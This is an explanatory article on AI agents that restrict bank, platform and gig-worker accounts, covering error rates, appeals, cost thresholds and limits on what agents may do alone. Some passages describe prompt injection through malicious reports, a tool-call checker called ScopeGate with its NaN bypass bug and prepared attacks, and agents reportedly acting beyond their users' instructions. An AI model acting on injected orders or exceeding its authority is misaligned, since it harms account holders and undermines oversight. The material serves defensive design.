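# AI agents that restrict user accounts: override, logging and liability

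## What happens when an AI agent restricts an account?

An account restriction is any measure that limits what a person can do with an account. Banks restrict accounts when they suspect fraud or money laundering, and social platforms do so when a user seems to have broken their rules. Employers restrict a staff login when an intruder seems to have taken it over. Ride-hailing and delivery companies restrict workers' accounts when their ratings fall or a trip looks fraudulent. Software has long helped to find these cases, and in some it has imposed the restriction by itself. Newer AI agents can also do much of the investigating that staff used to do.

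An AI agent is software that uses a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) to work through a task in several steps, and it can act on other systems through tools. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines agents as systems that "perceive and act upon their environment with a degree of autonomy", as quoted in a client note by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Unlike a chatbot, an agent connected to a bank's systems can block a card as well as explain why the bank might do so.

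Those connections work through tool calls, which are single instructions from an agent to another system, such as "freeze account 123". The language model only produces text. Engineers give it a list of available tools, and when it writes a request in the agreed format, ordinary software passes the request to the banking system and returns the result so that the model can continue. Some tools only read data, such as a year of transactions, while others make changes. Whether an agent can freeze an account or only recommend a freeze therefore depends on which tools the institution has connected and whether the software waits for a person's approval before carrying out the call.

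### The bakery

In this invented example, a sole trader who runs a bakery has $14,000 in a business account. Of that, $9,600 came from three unusual transfers, which were deposits for wedding catering. On Friday at 18:42, the bank's AI agent freezes the whole account, including the $4,400 unrelated to the transfers. The owner cannot use the account to pay wages due on Monday. A member of the bank's staff lifts the freeze on Tuesday at 10:00, a little over 87 hours after it began. By then the owner has lost $1,150.

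The owner is the account holder. The bank is the deployer, the institution that uses the agent on its own account holders. The bank bought the agent from a vendor, which built it on a language model that another company, the model developer, had trained. The employee who lifts the freeze is the reviewer. One company can fill several of these roles, such as when a large platform trains its own model and uses it on its own users.

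### From signal to review

A restriction starts with a signal that draws attention to the account. In the bakery's case, the signal is the three transfers, which average $3,200 and stand out from the account's usual income. A signal can also be a combination of small things. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describes a case from early tests of its newer enforcement systems in which someone logged in to an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Meta says each change would look harmless to a human reviewer, but the system identified the combination as an attempted takeover.

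The agent then gathers evidence, making a separate tool call for each look-up. At a bank, it might fetch past transactions, the identity records from when the customer opened the account, and whatever the bank knows about the senders. It can only use information its tools can access. The bakery's catering contracts are the only evidence that would settle the matter, but they are missing from the case because they are in the owner's files.

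The agent uses this material to produce a conclusion, typically a written summary of the main risk factors and a proposed measure. Like bank investigators, it can compare account activity with "typologies", descriptions of known laundering patterns. One such pattern is the money mule, an account that receives criminal money and passes it on. A run of large payments into a small business account fits the first half of that pattern, but a bakery could receive similar payments in a month with many wedding orders.

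If the agent has the authority to act, it then makes the tool call. The restriction starts for the account holder at that point, whatever anyone decides later. The bakery's agent sends the call at 18:42, and the banking system stops payments from the account.

The institution then has to tell the account holder. Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026) describes an in-app message that gives drivers the reason for losing access, a button to request a review and a way to upload video or documents. Banks often have less freedom to explain a restriction. A bank that has filed a suspicious activity report, a confidential report of possible crime to the authorities, may have to withhold its reasons.

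A person can approve a restriction before the agent makes the tool call, or review it afterwards as a check or on appeal. Some institutions do both, but no one reviews some restrictions at all. The bakery's bank reviews restrictions afterwards, so the owner goes a weekend and a payday without the money before anyone at the bank looks at the case.

### What is new about agents

Automatic restrictions existed well before AI agents. The oldest form is the fixed rule, which Deloitte's *Agentic AI in Banking* sums up as "if threshold X is breached, do Y". For example, a bank might flag every incoming transfer above $3,000 to a small business account. Anyone who reads the rule can predict what it will do, which makes it easy to audit. But it also flags legitimate large payments, such as one for a wedding, and a launderer who learns the threshold can stay below it.

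The next systems used statistical models, which learn from past cases and give each transaction or customer a score. HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a set of case studies from Hong Kong's banking regulator, describes a regional bank that scores customers from 0 (lowest risk) to 1 (highest), and a global bank that scores more than a billion transactions a month. These scores usually feed a queue, and analysts work through the cases at the top. American Banker noted in 2025 that banks had used AI to sift alerts this way for years.

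A score can also trigger a preset action. Another large bank in the HKMA collection used scoring to sort new account applications into pass, reject or human review. It also connected its monitoring of existing customers to fraud controls that freeze funds in near real time, without an agent. The bank's model raised 42% of customers from medium risk under the older rules to high risk. The bank escalated 70% of them for investigation and ended its relationship with 40%, though HKMA leaves unclear whether the 40% is of the whole group or of those investigated.

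The agent works between the signal and the action. After a high score, a person used to open the case, decide which records to pull, read them and form a view. *Agentic AI and Banks*, from the trade publication PYMNTS, describes how an agent could take over this work in a fraud case. Before a person enters the process, the agent assembles account histories, cross-references customer records, summarises the findings and recommends next steps. The order of the steps can depend on what the agent finds, so nobody fixes the full sequence in advance. An agent can also work with free text, such as a payment reference or a customer's explanation, and can choose among several measures where a rule has just one.

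In the bakery example, a fixed rule would have raised an alert over the size of the transfers for an analyst to review. A scoring system might have added up the unusual features and triggered a preset block if the total passed a threshold. The agent looks through the account, finds nothing that explains the payments, writes a plausible paragraph about mule activity and selects a freeze. This is closer to what a human investigator does, and it may well be more accurate on average. But as Deloitte points out, it is also harder to audit than a rule, because the software adapts its actions to the context.

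### From flag to termination

Restrictions differ in how much they take away and in what has to happen before they end.

| Measure | Effect on the account | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Marks the account for further checks; the holder can still use it | The checks finish, or a stronger measure follows |
| Hold | Limits the account until a set time | It lapses by itself unless someone renews it |
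| Freeze | Stops money or data from moving | Someone has to lift it |
| Suspension | Withdraws access for a time | The institution restores access |
| Termination | Withdraws access for good | It ends only if someone reverses the decision |

Unlike a freeze, which stays in place until a person lifts it, a hold expires unless someone renews it. If the agent had placed a 24-hour hold on the bakery's account and nobody had renewed it, the hold would have lapsed on Saturday evening and the wages could have gone out on Monday.

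Terms for these measures vary. Uber reserves "deactivation" for permanent loss of access and says that most access problems are temporary, often because of an expired document. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, uses the word for both temporary and permanent measures. A restriction can also be partial. Uber says that a courier who has a problem with an alcohol delivery may lose only alcohol orders and keep food deliveries and passenger trips.

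### Who acts and who recommends

In the deployments that companies and regulators have described publicly, agents built on language models mostly investigate cases and recommend actions. The software that restricts accounts on its own mostly uses older technology. Meta's new enforcement systems appear to be the main exception.

In May 2026 FIS, which supplies software to banks, announced a Financial Crimes AI Agent for money-laundering investigations (FIS, 2026). FIS is the vendor, Anthropic is the model developer (its Claude models do the reasoning), and BMO and Amalgamated Bank are to be the first deployers. When a case opens, the agent is meant to collect evidence from across the bank's systems, compare it with known money-laundering patterns and bring the riskiest cases to an investigator.

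The FIS agent makes recommendations but does not act on them. Anthropic's head of financial services said that "every decision stays with the investigator". FIS forecast that the agent would cut investigations to minutes, from "hours" in one part of the announcement and from "days" in another. The product was still in development, with general release planned for the second half of 2026. FIS's ambition goes further than this product, as its chief executive said in the same announcement that every bank "wants AI that acts, not just assists".

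Hong Kong's banks were at a similar stage in mid-2026. The HKMA found that they used AI largely to summarise cases, sort alerts and draft reports, and that very few had autonomous agents in their core detection systems. The regional bank with the 0-to-1 scores was still testing an agent that writes investigation reports. The bakery's bank, which lets an agent freeze an account with no approval, therefore goes a step beyond what banks have made public. But agents that investigate and controls that freeze funds in near real time both exist, and joining them takes only one more tool connection.

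**Social platforms.** Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use advanced AI systems for more of its enforcement over the following years and rely less on outside contractors. The new tools build on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) calls the end state "AI-first enforcement" and says the company will switch only where a system has consistently outperformed the existing methods in all its tests. Meta had begun to deploy the new systems by the time it published its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

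These systems take action, but Meta says people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police. Meta has not described the systems in enough detail to show whether each one works in several steps with tools, as an agent does, or only classifies what it receives.

Some users describe the appeals differently. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), drawing on reporting by the New York Times, describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. She appealed, and a week later learned that she had lost and could not ask for another review. The Next Web describes that appeal as automated too. A Meta spokesman replied that the company's older tools had banned all five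 accounts the Times raised. If so, those bans are little evidence of how well the newer tools work, which Meta says make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff.

**Staff accounts.** Microsoft sells a security agent that recommends actions and a separate product, Defender, that acts automatically. Defender has included "automatic attack disruption" since 2023. When signals from email, devices and logins together point to an attack in progress, it disables the staff account that the attacker seems to be using. Microsoft (2025) calls these "policy-bound actions", meaning that the possible responses are set in advance. According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender detects attacks using a mixture of models, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models.

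Microsoft says the detectors that trigger these actions are at least 99% precise on its own production data, so up to one detection in a hundred could be false. The customer's security team can undo every action and can exempt particular accounts beforehand, though Microsoft advises against exemptions. The argument for letting software act first is that it is faster. Microsoft says ransomware, which locks an organisation's files for money, can encrypt an entire network in under an hour.

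The second product is the Identity Risk Management Agent, which Microsoft was offering as a preview in mid-2026. It examines up to 100 risky users in a run of 10 to 15 minutes. For each user, it reviews suspicious sign-ins, writes a risk summary and suggests a remedy, which an administrator has to approve. Customers can tell the agent which remedies they prefer, and it stores those preferences for later runs, but they only affect its recommendations. Nobody can stop or pause a run once it has started, though this matters little while the agent can only suggest remedies.

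The best-documented cases of software restricting gig workers' accounts come from Uber, and involve ratings and fraud signals rather than language-model agents. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company almost €825 million for deactivating drivers automatically. The conduct dates from 2018 to 2022, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate a fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. Uber says the suspensions were usually brief. The authority also found that software had permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. Uber denies this and plans to appeal.

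In a more recent case, software and staff shared the work of deactivating an account. Umair Ayyub, a courier in Canberra with more than 5,800 Uber Eats deliveries, lost his account in July 2025 because his satisfaction rating had fallen below 85%. HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* (2026) reports what Australia's Fair Work Commission found about the process. Customers and merchants had rated only 7.2% of all deliveries. Software sent the warnings and then a preliminary deactivation notice without human involvement. A review team in the Philippines or India read Ayyub's reply and made the decision on 3 June, but Uber did not send him the final notice until 8 July.

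In April 2026 the Commission ruled the deactivation unfair and ordered Uber to reactivate his account. The reviewers had been allowed to consider only five prescribed matters, which did not include his explanation about Canberra's parking and traffic and the difficulty of delivering to apartment buildings. A language-model agent could read such an explanation in seconds, but under the same instructions it would also have to disregard it.

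## How often are these restrictions wrong, and why?

Fraud is rare, so even a good detector can be wrong most of the times it restricts an account. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its system freezes 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the innocent ones, which comes to 900 fraudulent accounts and 9,990 innocent ones. About 8% of the 10,890 freezes are correct.

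The system handles 99% of all accounts correctly, but only 8% of its restrictions are right. The 8%, which statisticians call precision, is the relevant number for the owner of a frozen account. The 90% is recall, the share of guilty accounts that the system catches, and the 1% is the false-positive rate, the share of innocent accounts that it freezes. If the bank cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1%, the system freezes 999 innocent accounts and precision rises to about 47%. The bank could also run a simple filter first. If the filter narrows the field to 10,000 accounts that include all 1,000 fraudsters, the original system makes 900 right freezes and 90 wrong ones, a precision of 91%.

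A stricter threshold also improves precision, but it lets more fraud through. *SeqLLM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that ranks merchants by risk at WeChat Pay, a Chinese payment service. The model scored about 990,000 merchants a day for 30 days, and the researchers waited another 30 days for evidence of wrongdoing. Of the roughly 99 merchants a day in the top 0.01%, 97% proved risky, compared with 33% of the roughly 9,900 a day in the top 1%. Acting on the top 1% would catch about 3,200 risky merchants a day instead of 96, but it would also affect some 6,700 against whom no evidence turned up.

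### Appeals and reversals

The largest published figures come from appeals. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, users can contest decisions about their content or accounts through a platform's own complaints process. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million contested decisions, and platforms reversed 30% of them. The figure covers deleted posts as well as suspended accounts, and it is not specific to AI decisions.

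Reversal rates differ between platforms. Excluding 865 duplicates, Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 3,488 appeals from EU users in the second half of 2025 and rejected 3,935, so it reversed 47% of the contested decisions. Independent dispute bodies, such as Appeals Centre Europe, overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, though they reviewed only about 1,800 disputes.

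None of these percentages is an error rate, because only some people appeal. Say a platform suspends 1,000 accounts, 200 of them wrongly. Of the wrongly suspended users, 100 appeal, and so do 80 of the 800 who broke the rules. If reviewers judge every appeal correctly, they reverse 100 of the 180 suspensions appealed, or 56%, although only 20% of all the suspensions were wrong.

Dividing successful appeals by all restrictions can understate the error rate. In a three-month trial, WeChat Pay's older model had a precision of 92.0%, so 8% of the merchants it picked had no confirmed wrongdoing. In live use, 12% of the merchants it acted against appealed and 8% of those appeals succeeded, which is about 1% of all its restrictions. The newer model had a precision of 97.5% and no successful appeals. The older model may have been wrong up to eight times as often as its rate of successful appeals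 indicates, though the trial and live figures cover different periods, and a merchant with no confirmed wrongdoing after 30 days may still be guilty.

Reviewers make mistakes too. At Meta, trained outside reviewers agreed with the company's experts on 84% of a set of hard cases, according to *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026). *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) found that a majority vote of three people can differ measurably from one person's review. An appeal may therefore restore an account that deserved its suspension or leave an innocent person locked out.

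A better method is to re-check a sample of decisions whether or not anyone complained, as Michigan's unemployment agency eventually did with its automated fraud findings. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) did this for posts on the social network Bluesky. Two researchers judged each post separately, and a third settled disagreements. By their judgement, 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had moderated were unsafe, so about one in six was not. In a random sample of posts, 2.7% were unsafe. At that base rate, the detector from the million-account example would have a precision of 71% instead of 8%.

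### Meta's claim

Meta's newer tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, according to figures a spokesman gave in July 2026, as reported by The Next Web. Both figures are relative. For example, if staff get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, the tools would get 8.7 wrong. Without the starting rate, nobody outside Meta can work out how many users the remaining mistakes affect. Even with a 13% lower error rate, the tools would make more mistakes in total if they made over about 15% more decisions than staff did.

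The 13% comes from Meta's own tests, and some of its employees are less confident. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) relays interviews in which unnamed staff said the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and frequently remove content that should stay up. One employee pointed out that software works faster than people, so it can make mistakes at a greater scale.

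Individual cases show that serious errors happen, but not how often. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals, but an unknown number of them did break the rules. Errors that Meta admits are firmer evidence. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that in autumn 2026 Meta blamed its own systems for restrictions on the No Kings protest coalition, a Senate candidate in Florida and the campaign of Brazil's President Lula.

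### Tests of language-model agents

The most informative test of an agent also comes from Meta. Palma and colleagues built an agent that investigates advertising accounts to decide whether a hacker has taken them over. It can take up to 25 steps and has 31 tools for looking up things such as payment patterns and the age of the website in an advert. It is instructed to assume there has been no takeover unless the evidence is strong. The researchers ran it on 397 hard cases that Meta's experts had also judged. The comparison with human reviewers included 50 accounts that hackers really had taken over.

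| Who made the decision | Hijacked accounts found (of 50) | Accounts wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46 | 138 | 25% |
| Human reviewers | 26 | about 25 | 51% |
| Statistical rules, using the agent's evidence | 33 | 41 | 45% |

The agent missed very few hijacked accounts, but three out of four accounts it flagged were not hijacked. The researchers then kept the agent's evidence but made the decision using rules that software had learned from cases the experts had labelled. This removed 97 of the false alarms but missed 13 more hijacked accounts, and the result was statistically indistinguishable from the human reviewers'. In live use, Meta applies the rules automatically and keeps a human reviewer only for some managed accounts, where a mistake would do the most damage.

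These cases were deliberately hard. On an easier set in which about 70% of the accounts were hijacked, the agent's precision was 81%. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive Google language model from 2025, and a stronger model might judge better.

In a smaller test, *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) compared an agent with the fraud score it had been given, using 60 uncertain cases from simulated mobile-money data, half of them fraudulent. The agent, built on an older open model (Llama 3.3 70B), could see the score, which came from an ordinary statistical model, and look up more evidence. It classified 39 cases correctly, compared with 43 when the score alone was used and anything of at least 0.5 was treated as fraud.

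A gap of four cases could be chance, but all eight times the agent departed from the score, it cleared a transaction scored as fraud. Six of those changes were wrong, and they let fraud through rather than harming innocent customers. The agent never used its option to pass a case to a person, and it gave a coherent written reason even when it was wrong.

That last finding matters for tests that measure whether experts accept an agent's work. *SHERLOCK* (2025) reports that in a live trial at the Chinese retailer JD.com, experts accepted 82% of risk analyses prepared with a language model, compared with 31% of those from the older rule-based system. The average review time also fell from about 15 minutes to three. The analyses may well have been better, but an expert who spends three minutes on a well-written case can also miss that it is wrong, and we can't tell from acceptance rates which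 of these happened.

Improving the software that raises the alerts can help more than adding an agent. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), a new statistical model replaced fixed rules for finding money mules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, and the share that proved genuine rose from 61% to over 89%, which implies that false alerts fell from about 82 a month to about 33. The language model in this system only wrote explanations for the analysts.

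Agents can also fail by doing too little. In *FraudBench*, Pai and Xian (2026) put four agents in charge of a simulated bank's customer service and had an AI caller try to trick them in 107 ways. The agents handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of the cases safely. All four did worst on money mules, where each handled only one or two of nine cases safely. The test included no honest customers, so it does not measure how often an agent would wrongly refuse them. A bank that tuned its agent on these attacks alone might end up with one that freezes far too many accounts.

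### Missing context

The agent raised 109 of the 138 false alarms in Meta's test because it found a change in an advert's content, language or target country. Hackers make such changes, but so do businesses that launch a product or enter a new market. The bakery's three transfers were a similar change, and the bank's agent could not see the catering contracts that explained them.

Giving a model relevant background helps. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) tested several systems on synthetic money-laundering alerts. Simple rules had a precision of 18%. A language model that saw only the alert and some transactions reached 31%, below the 42% of an ordinary statistical model. Adding customer details, guidance on laundering patterns and similar past cases raised the language model's precision to 49%. Also checking whether its conclusion changed when key facts did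 raised it to 53%. Because the alerts were synthetic, the improvement is more informative than the exact percentages.

More data can make a model worse, though. When engineers at WeChat Pay added up to 1,000 past events per merchant to the older model as plain text, its precision fell from 92.0% to 83.0%. Li and colleagues think the long lists diluted the model's attention. Their own model, which reads the same events in a compact code, did better than either version.

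An agent can also stop looking too soon. Meta's agent had 31 tools but made only one tool call in the median case. That is efficient when the first look-up settles the matter, but in an ambiguous case the agent may never open the record that contains the innocent explanation.

### Errors that carry forward

An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. If each of eight steps is right 95% of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, all eight are right only 66% of the time (0.95^8). Real agents can notice and correct errors, so this figure illustrates the risk but doesn't forecast how often agents fail.

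Pai and Xian measured the effect of one such early step, finding the right policy. When they gave Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of their four agents, the bank policies it needed for each case, it handled 64.5% of the attacks safely. When it had to find the right policy itself among 698 documents, it handled 51.0% safely. An agent that starts from the wrong policy can reach the wrong decision even if it reasons well.

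Sharma describes how one piece of evidence can outweigh the rest. In one case, the agent cleared a fraudulent transaction because it was closer to the nearest legitimate past example than to the nearest fraudulent one. The agent did this despite a fraud score of 0.677, which it had called the strongest evidence, and despite payments into the receiving account from nine different senders, which it had flagged as possibly suspicious. The agent departed from the score eight times, each time because of the same comparison, so the fault was systematic and would repeat across thousands of accounts.

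### Linked accounts

Platforms and banks look at connections between accounts because criminals often control several. But if an institution restricts all of a person's accounts together, one mistaken finding produces several wrongful restrictions.

Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost three accounts in September 2026: a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts, one of them for her dog. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian press reports, says that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken. Meta has not explained why she lost all three at once, so only the timing suggests they were linked. Bans can also spread to services that people use for different purposes. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, whom Meta has banned three times, described being locked out of WhatsApp, which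 much of Europe uses to organise work and childcare.

Connections between accounts can also make an innocent account look suspicious. Ten of the false alarms in Meta's test involved advertising agencies, whose work across the accounts of many unrelated businesses can look much like an intruder's activity.

If the bank had also frozen the bakery owner's personal account under a linked restriction, the owner could not have paid Monday's wages from savings there.

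### False reports and hijacked accounts

Some wrongful restrictions start with false complaints. WeChat Pay's model uses customer complaints along with payment records, because victims often notice a fraud first. If a competitor sent ten false complaints about the bakery, an agent that couldn't check who sent them might treat them as independent evidence for a freeze.

A malicious report can also contain instructions to the agent, such as an order to close the reported account. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In FraudBench, each of the four agents safely handled six to eight of nine such attacks. But those attackers wanted something from the bank for themselves, and none of the tests described here measured how often false reports get someone else's account restricted.

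A related error is to blame account owners for what hijackers did. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but Meta restored the accounts only after the New York Times intervened. It was reasonable to stop the hackers from using the accounts, but Meta treated Rodney as the culprit and deleted her accounts when she needed help to recover them.

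### Customers' own AI agents

People now give AI agents access to their accounts, which creates a new kind of false alarm. An agent may log in from an unfamiliar computer and work through a series of tasks very quickly, much as an intruder would.

In November 2026 Joe Thomas, who runs an epoxy countertop business in South Carolina, sued Meta after it disabled his business's Facebook pages. He had given Muse, Meta's own AI agent, access to the pages, where it made and posted videos. Koebler (2026) reports in *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* that Meta's moderation system disabled the pages because it had flagged the agent as a suspected hacker. Thomas finds his customers through Facebook adverts, and he says that new enquiries stopped for the week or so that the pages were down. He claims to have lost at least $25,000 of work and is seeking $75,000.

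Thomas says the agent prepared and filed the lawsuit by itself. It also contacted journalists, regulators and the office of Senator Tim Scott. After Scott's office took up the matter, a Meta employee contacted Thomas, and he soon regained access. He claims that one part of Meta locked him out for using a tool that another part had sold him. The court has not yet tested this claim or his account of the losses.

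Banks face the same difficulty with more at stake. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside AI agents from its platforms and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Usually a customer had given the agent their login details. People familiar with the matter said some agents also contacted call centres or appeared to act without the user's instructions, though Morgan Stanley said it had seen no "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. Many banks cannot tell whether the customer directed an agent's actions. One executive said the bank struggled to distinguish an authorised agent from one that had broken in.

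Most of the banks allow, or are moving towards, read-only access, which lets an agent see an account without moving money. That would remove some of the danger, but it would not help a customer whose agent logs in with an ordinary password and looks like a thief. Most banks require customers to log in themselves, so a bank that blocks such a login may be enforcing its terms correctly. Ending the agent's session deals with that breach. If the bank also freezes the account as stolen, it punishes a customer who has done nothing dishonest, and the restriction should count as a false positive.

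## What should an agent be able to do without a person?

An institution can decide separately for each action whether an agent may take it alone. For example, it can let the agent flag accounts but not terminate them, because a mistaken flag takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, while a mistaken termination can destroy someone's business.

### When a restriction does more good than harm

Take a single account. Let p be the probability that it is fraudulent, L the loss that a restriction would prevent if it is, and C the harm that the restriction would do if the holder is innocent. On average, restricting the account prevents a loss of p × L and does harm of (1 − p) × C. The restriction is worth it when

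p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

If a freeze would prevent a loss of $2,700 and would cost an innocent holder $300, the threshold is 300 / 3,000, or 10%. The threshold is low because a missed fraud costs nine times as much as a mistaken freeze. A short hold that costs an innocent holder $30 lowers it to 30 / 2,730, or about 1.1%. In the earlier million-account example, about 8% of the accounts the detector flagged were involved in fraud, so freezing all of them would do more harm than good, but placing a short hold on each would be worthwhile.

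The 1.1% threshold applies only if the hold prevents as much loss as the freeze. A patient fraudster can wait until the hold lapses if nobody reviews the case first. If holds prevent only a fifth of the loss, L falls to $540 and the threshold rises to 5.3%.

A bank also has to compare the measures with each other. Suppose the hold prevents $2,500 of the loss and the freeze prevents all $2,700. The freeze then saves another $200 if the account is fraudulent and does another $270 of harm if it isn't, so it beats the hold only when p is above 270 / 470, or 57%. An account with a 30% chance of fraud passes the 10% test for a freeze, but a hold is still the better response.

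We can use the same arithmetic to decide when to involve a person. If the agent freezes that 30% account at once, the expected harm to an innocent holder is 0.7 × $300, or $210. Suppose a review costs $20 in staff time, and the reviewer recognises half of the innocent customers and never clears a fraudster. Review before the freeze then avoids $105 of harm. But if one fraudster in ten moves the money while the case is waiting, the delay costs $81, which leaves a net gain of only $4 after staff time. If the agent first places a short hold, the money can't leave during the review. The hold adds $21 of expected harm, so the net gain is $64 after staff time.

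### Harms that the averages hide

The $300 is an average, so some innocent customers may lose much more. For example, the average is $300 if 95 customers lose $50 each and five lose $5,050 each. For those five, the threshold for a freeze should be 65% instead of 10%. The bank can sometimes identify such customers in advance, for example because they pay wages from the account at the end of every month.

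Money also can't repair every harm. A tenant who misses the rent may lose their home, and a pensioner who loses their life savings to a fraudster may never recover. A bank can assign a very large cost to either harm, but the answer then depends almost entirely on the figure it chose. For harms like these, a fixed limit that applies whatever the value of p is easier to defend.

L and C also usually fall on different people. An innocent customer bears most of C, so a bank that counts only its own costs will treat C as close to zero and restrict almost anyone. Even if C includes the customer's costs and is set at $30, the rule allows holds on up to 90 innocent people for each fraudster. Comparing the totals doesn't show that it is fair to inconvenience 90 people to save one victim $2,700, though it may be reasonable.

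To estimate p, the probability of fraud, the bank needs to know what share of past cases with similar scores turned out to be fraud. A language model can write that it is 85% sure, but it generates that figure as text, like the rest of its answer. On the hard cases in Meta's test, only a quarter of the agent's flags were right.

### A table of powers

For a typical bank, the arithmetic leads to something like this:

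| Measure | Who can impose it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | The agent alone | The holder can still use the account |
| Short hold | The agent alone | It lapses after 24 hours, only a person can renew it, and it exempts wages and rent |
| Freeze or suspension | The agent, after one person approves | The approval covers one account and one use |
| Termination | A person only | The agent can prepare the evidence but has no tool for closing accounts |

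Termination is at the bottom because it is almost never urgent. A freeze stops the money, so closing the account prevents little further loss. If termination would save another $50 but do another $5,000 of harm to an innocent holder, p would have to be above 99% to justify it. A person can take a week to decide without much risk.

Other institutions will need different limits. Suppose a ride-hailing company can prevent $200 of inflated fares by holding a driver's account for three days, but an innocent driver would lose $300 in earnings. The threshold is then 60%, which a weak signal would not meet. The company could instead let the agent flag the trips and delay payment of the disputed fares while the driver keeps working.

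#### Holds that lapse

The time limit only works if the banking system enforces it. If the agent has to lift the hold itself, a crash or a lost connection leaves the account frozen after the limit has passed. The agent also shouldn't be able to renew its own hold, since it would probably repeat the reasoning that led to the first one.

How long a hold should last depends on when someone can review the case. A 24-hour hold placed on Friday evening won't stop fraud if it expires before reviewers return on Monday. A 72-hour hold lasts until they return but may block the account on payday. A bank that wants short holds at weekends therefore has to pay for weekend reviewers, and it should include that cost when assessing the staff savings a vendor promises.

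#### Caps on restrictions per hour

The cost rule treats every account separately, but an agent's mistakes often have a common cause. A faulty data feed or a misleading comparison can affect thousands of accounts in one night. If an agent normally places six holds an hour, the bank could cap it at 20 an hour and have it only flag further accounts until a person has checked. An overnight fault lasting ten hours would then put at most 200 accounts on hold. A second cap, on how many of one customer's accounts the agent can hold, would stop a single mistaken finding from locking that customer out of all of them.

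The objection to caps is that real attacks also hit many accounts at once. If criminals took over hundreds of accounts, the cap would let the agent protect only the first 20 customers. So reaching the cap should alert someone on duty who can raise it within minutes. The agent shouldn't be able to raise the cap itself, however convincing its explanation.

#### Exemptions for wages and rent

During a hold, the bank can still let through payments to employees and landlords whom the customer has paid regularly for, say, six months, up to the usual amount. This removes much of the harm to innocent customers and helps a fraudster little, because a new payee wouldn't qualify. A criminal could build up a history of false wages, but would have to start months in advance. The exemption can't apply where the law requires the bank to block the whole account.

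### Checks outside the model

An institution could write all these limits into the agent's instructions, but the agent might not follow them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how limits can get lost during a long task, when software condenses earlier material to make room. In one set of tests, such software kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. In another study the paper cites, 84–96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no matching control in the surrounding software.

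The alternative is to check each tool call after the model writes it and before it takes effect. A tool call includes arguments, which are values such as an account number, an amount and a duration. An agent may be authorized to use the "hold" tool but still enter the wrong account or too long a duration, such as 90 days.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, and they may check that an argument has the right form. By default, none checks whether the agent has permission to use the particular value in that argument. Shah and Kathrotia cite this audit as a sign that the toolkits lag behind controls researchers have already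 built. Developers can add a check or an approval step themselves, so products built with these toolkits may still have one.

To show what the gap allows, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, using a simulated payment system. LangChain carried it out. The same call failed when it first had to pass through ScopeGate, a checking program that Mellafe Zuvic wrote. ScopeGate contains no language model and works in a fixed order:

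1. It refuses any tool that isn't on the operator's list.
2. It compares restricted arguments, such as the destination account, with a list of permitted values.
3. For payments and refunds, it checks that the amount is a real number within a set limit.
4. For actions that software must not repeat by accident, it requires a key that identifies the request.
5. It allows the call only if every check has passed, and treats any error as a refusal.

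The third check exists partly because of a bug. An early version checked only whether the amount was above the limit. Computers have a special value meaning "not a number", and any comparison with it comes out false, so an amount with that value passed.

Mellafe Zuvic then tried 48 prepared attacks, and ScopeGate stopped all of them. It also stopped all 29 unauthorised calls from an AI attacker that was told why each attempt had failed. In a separate test, it let through all ten legitimate calls. The tests were small and run by the program's own designer, but they are enough to show that the check is practical.

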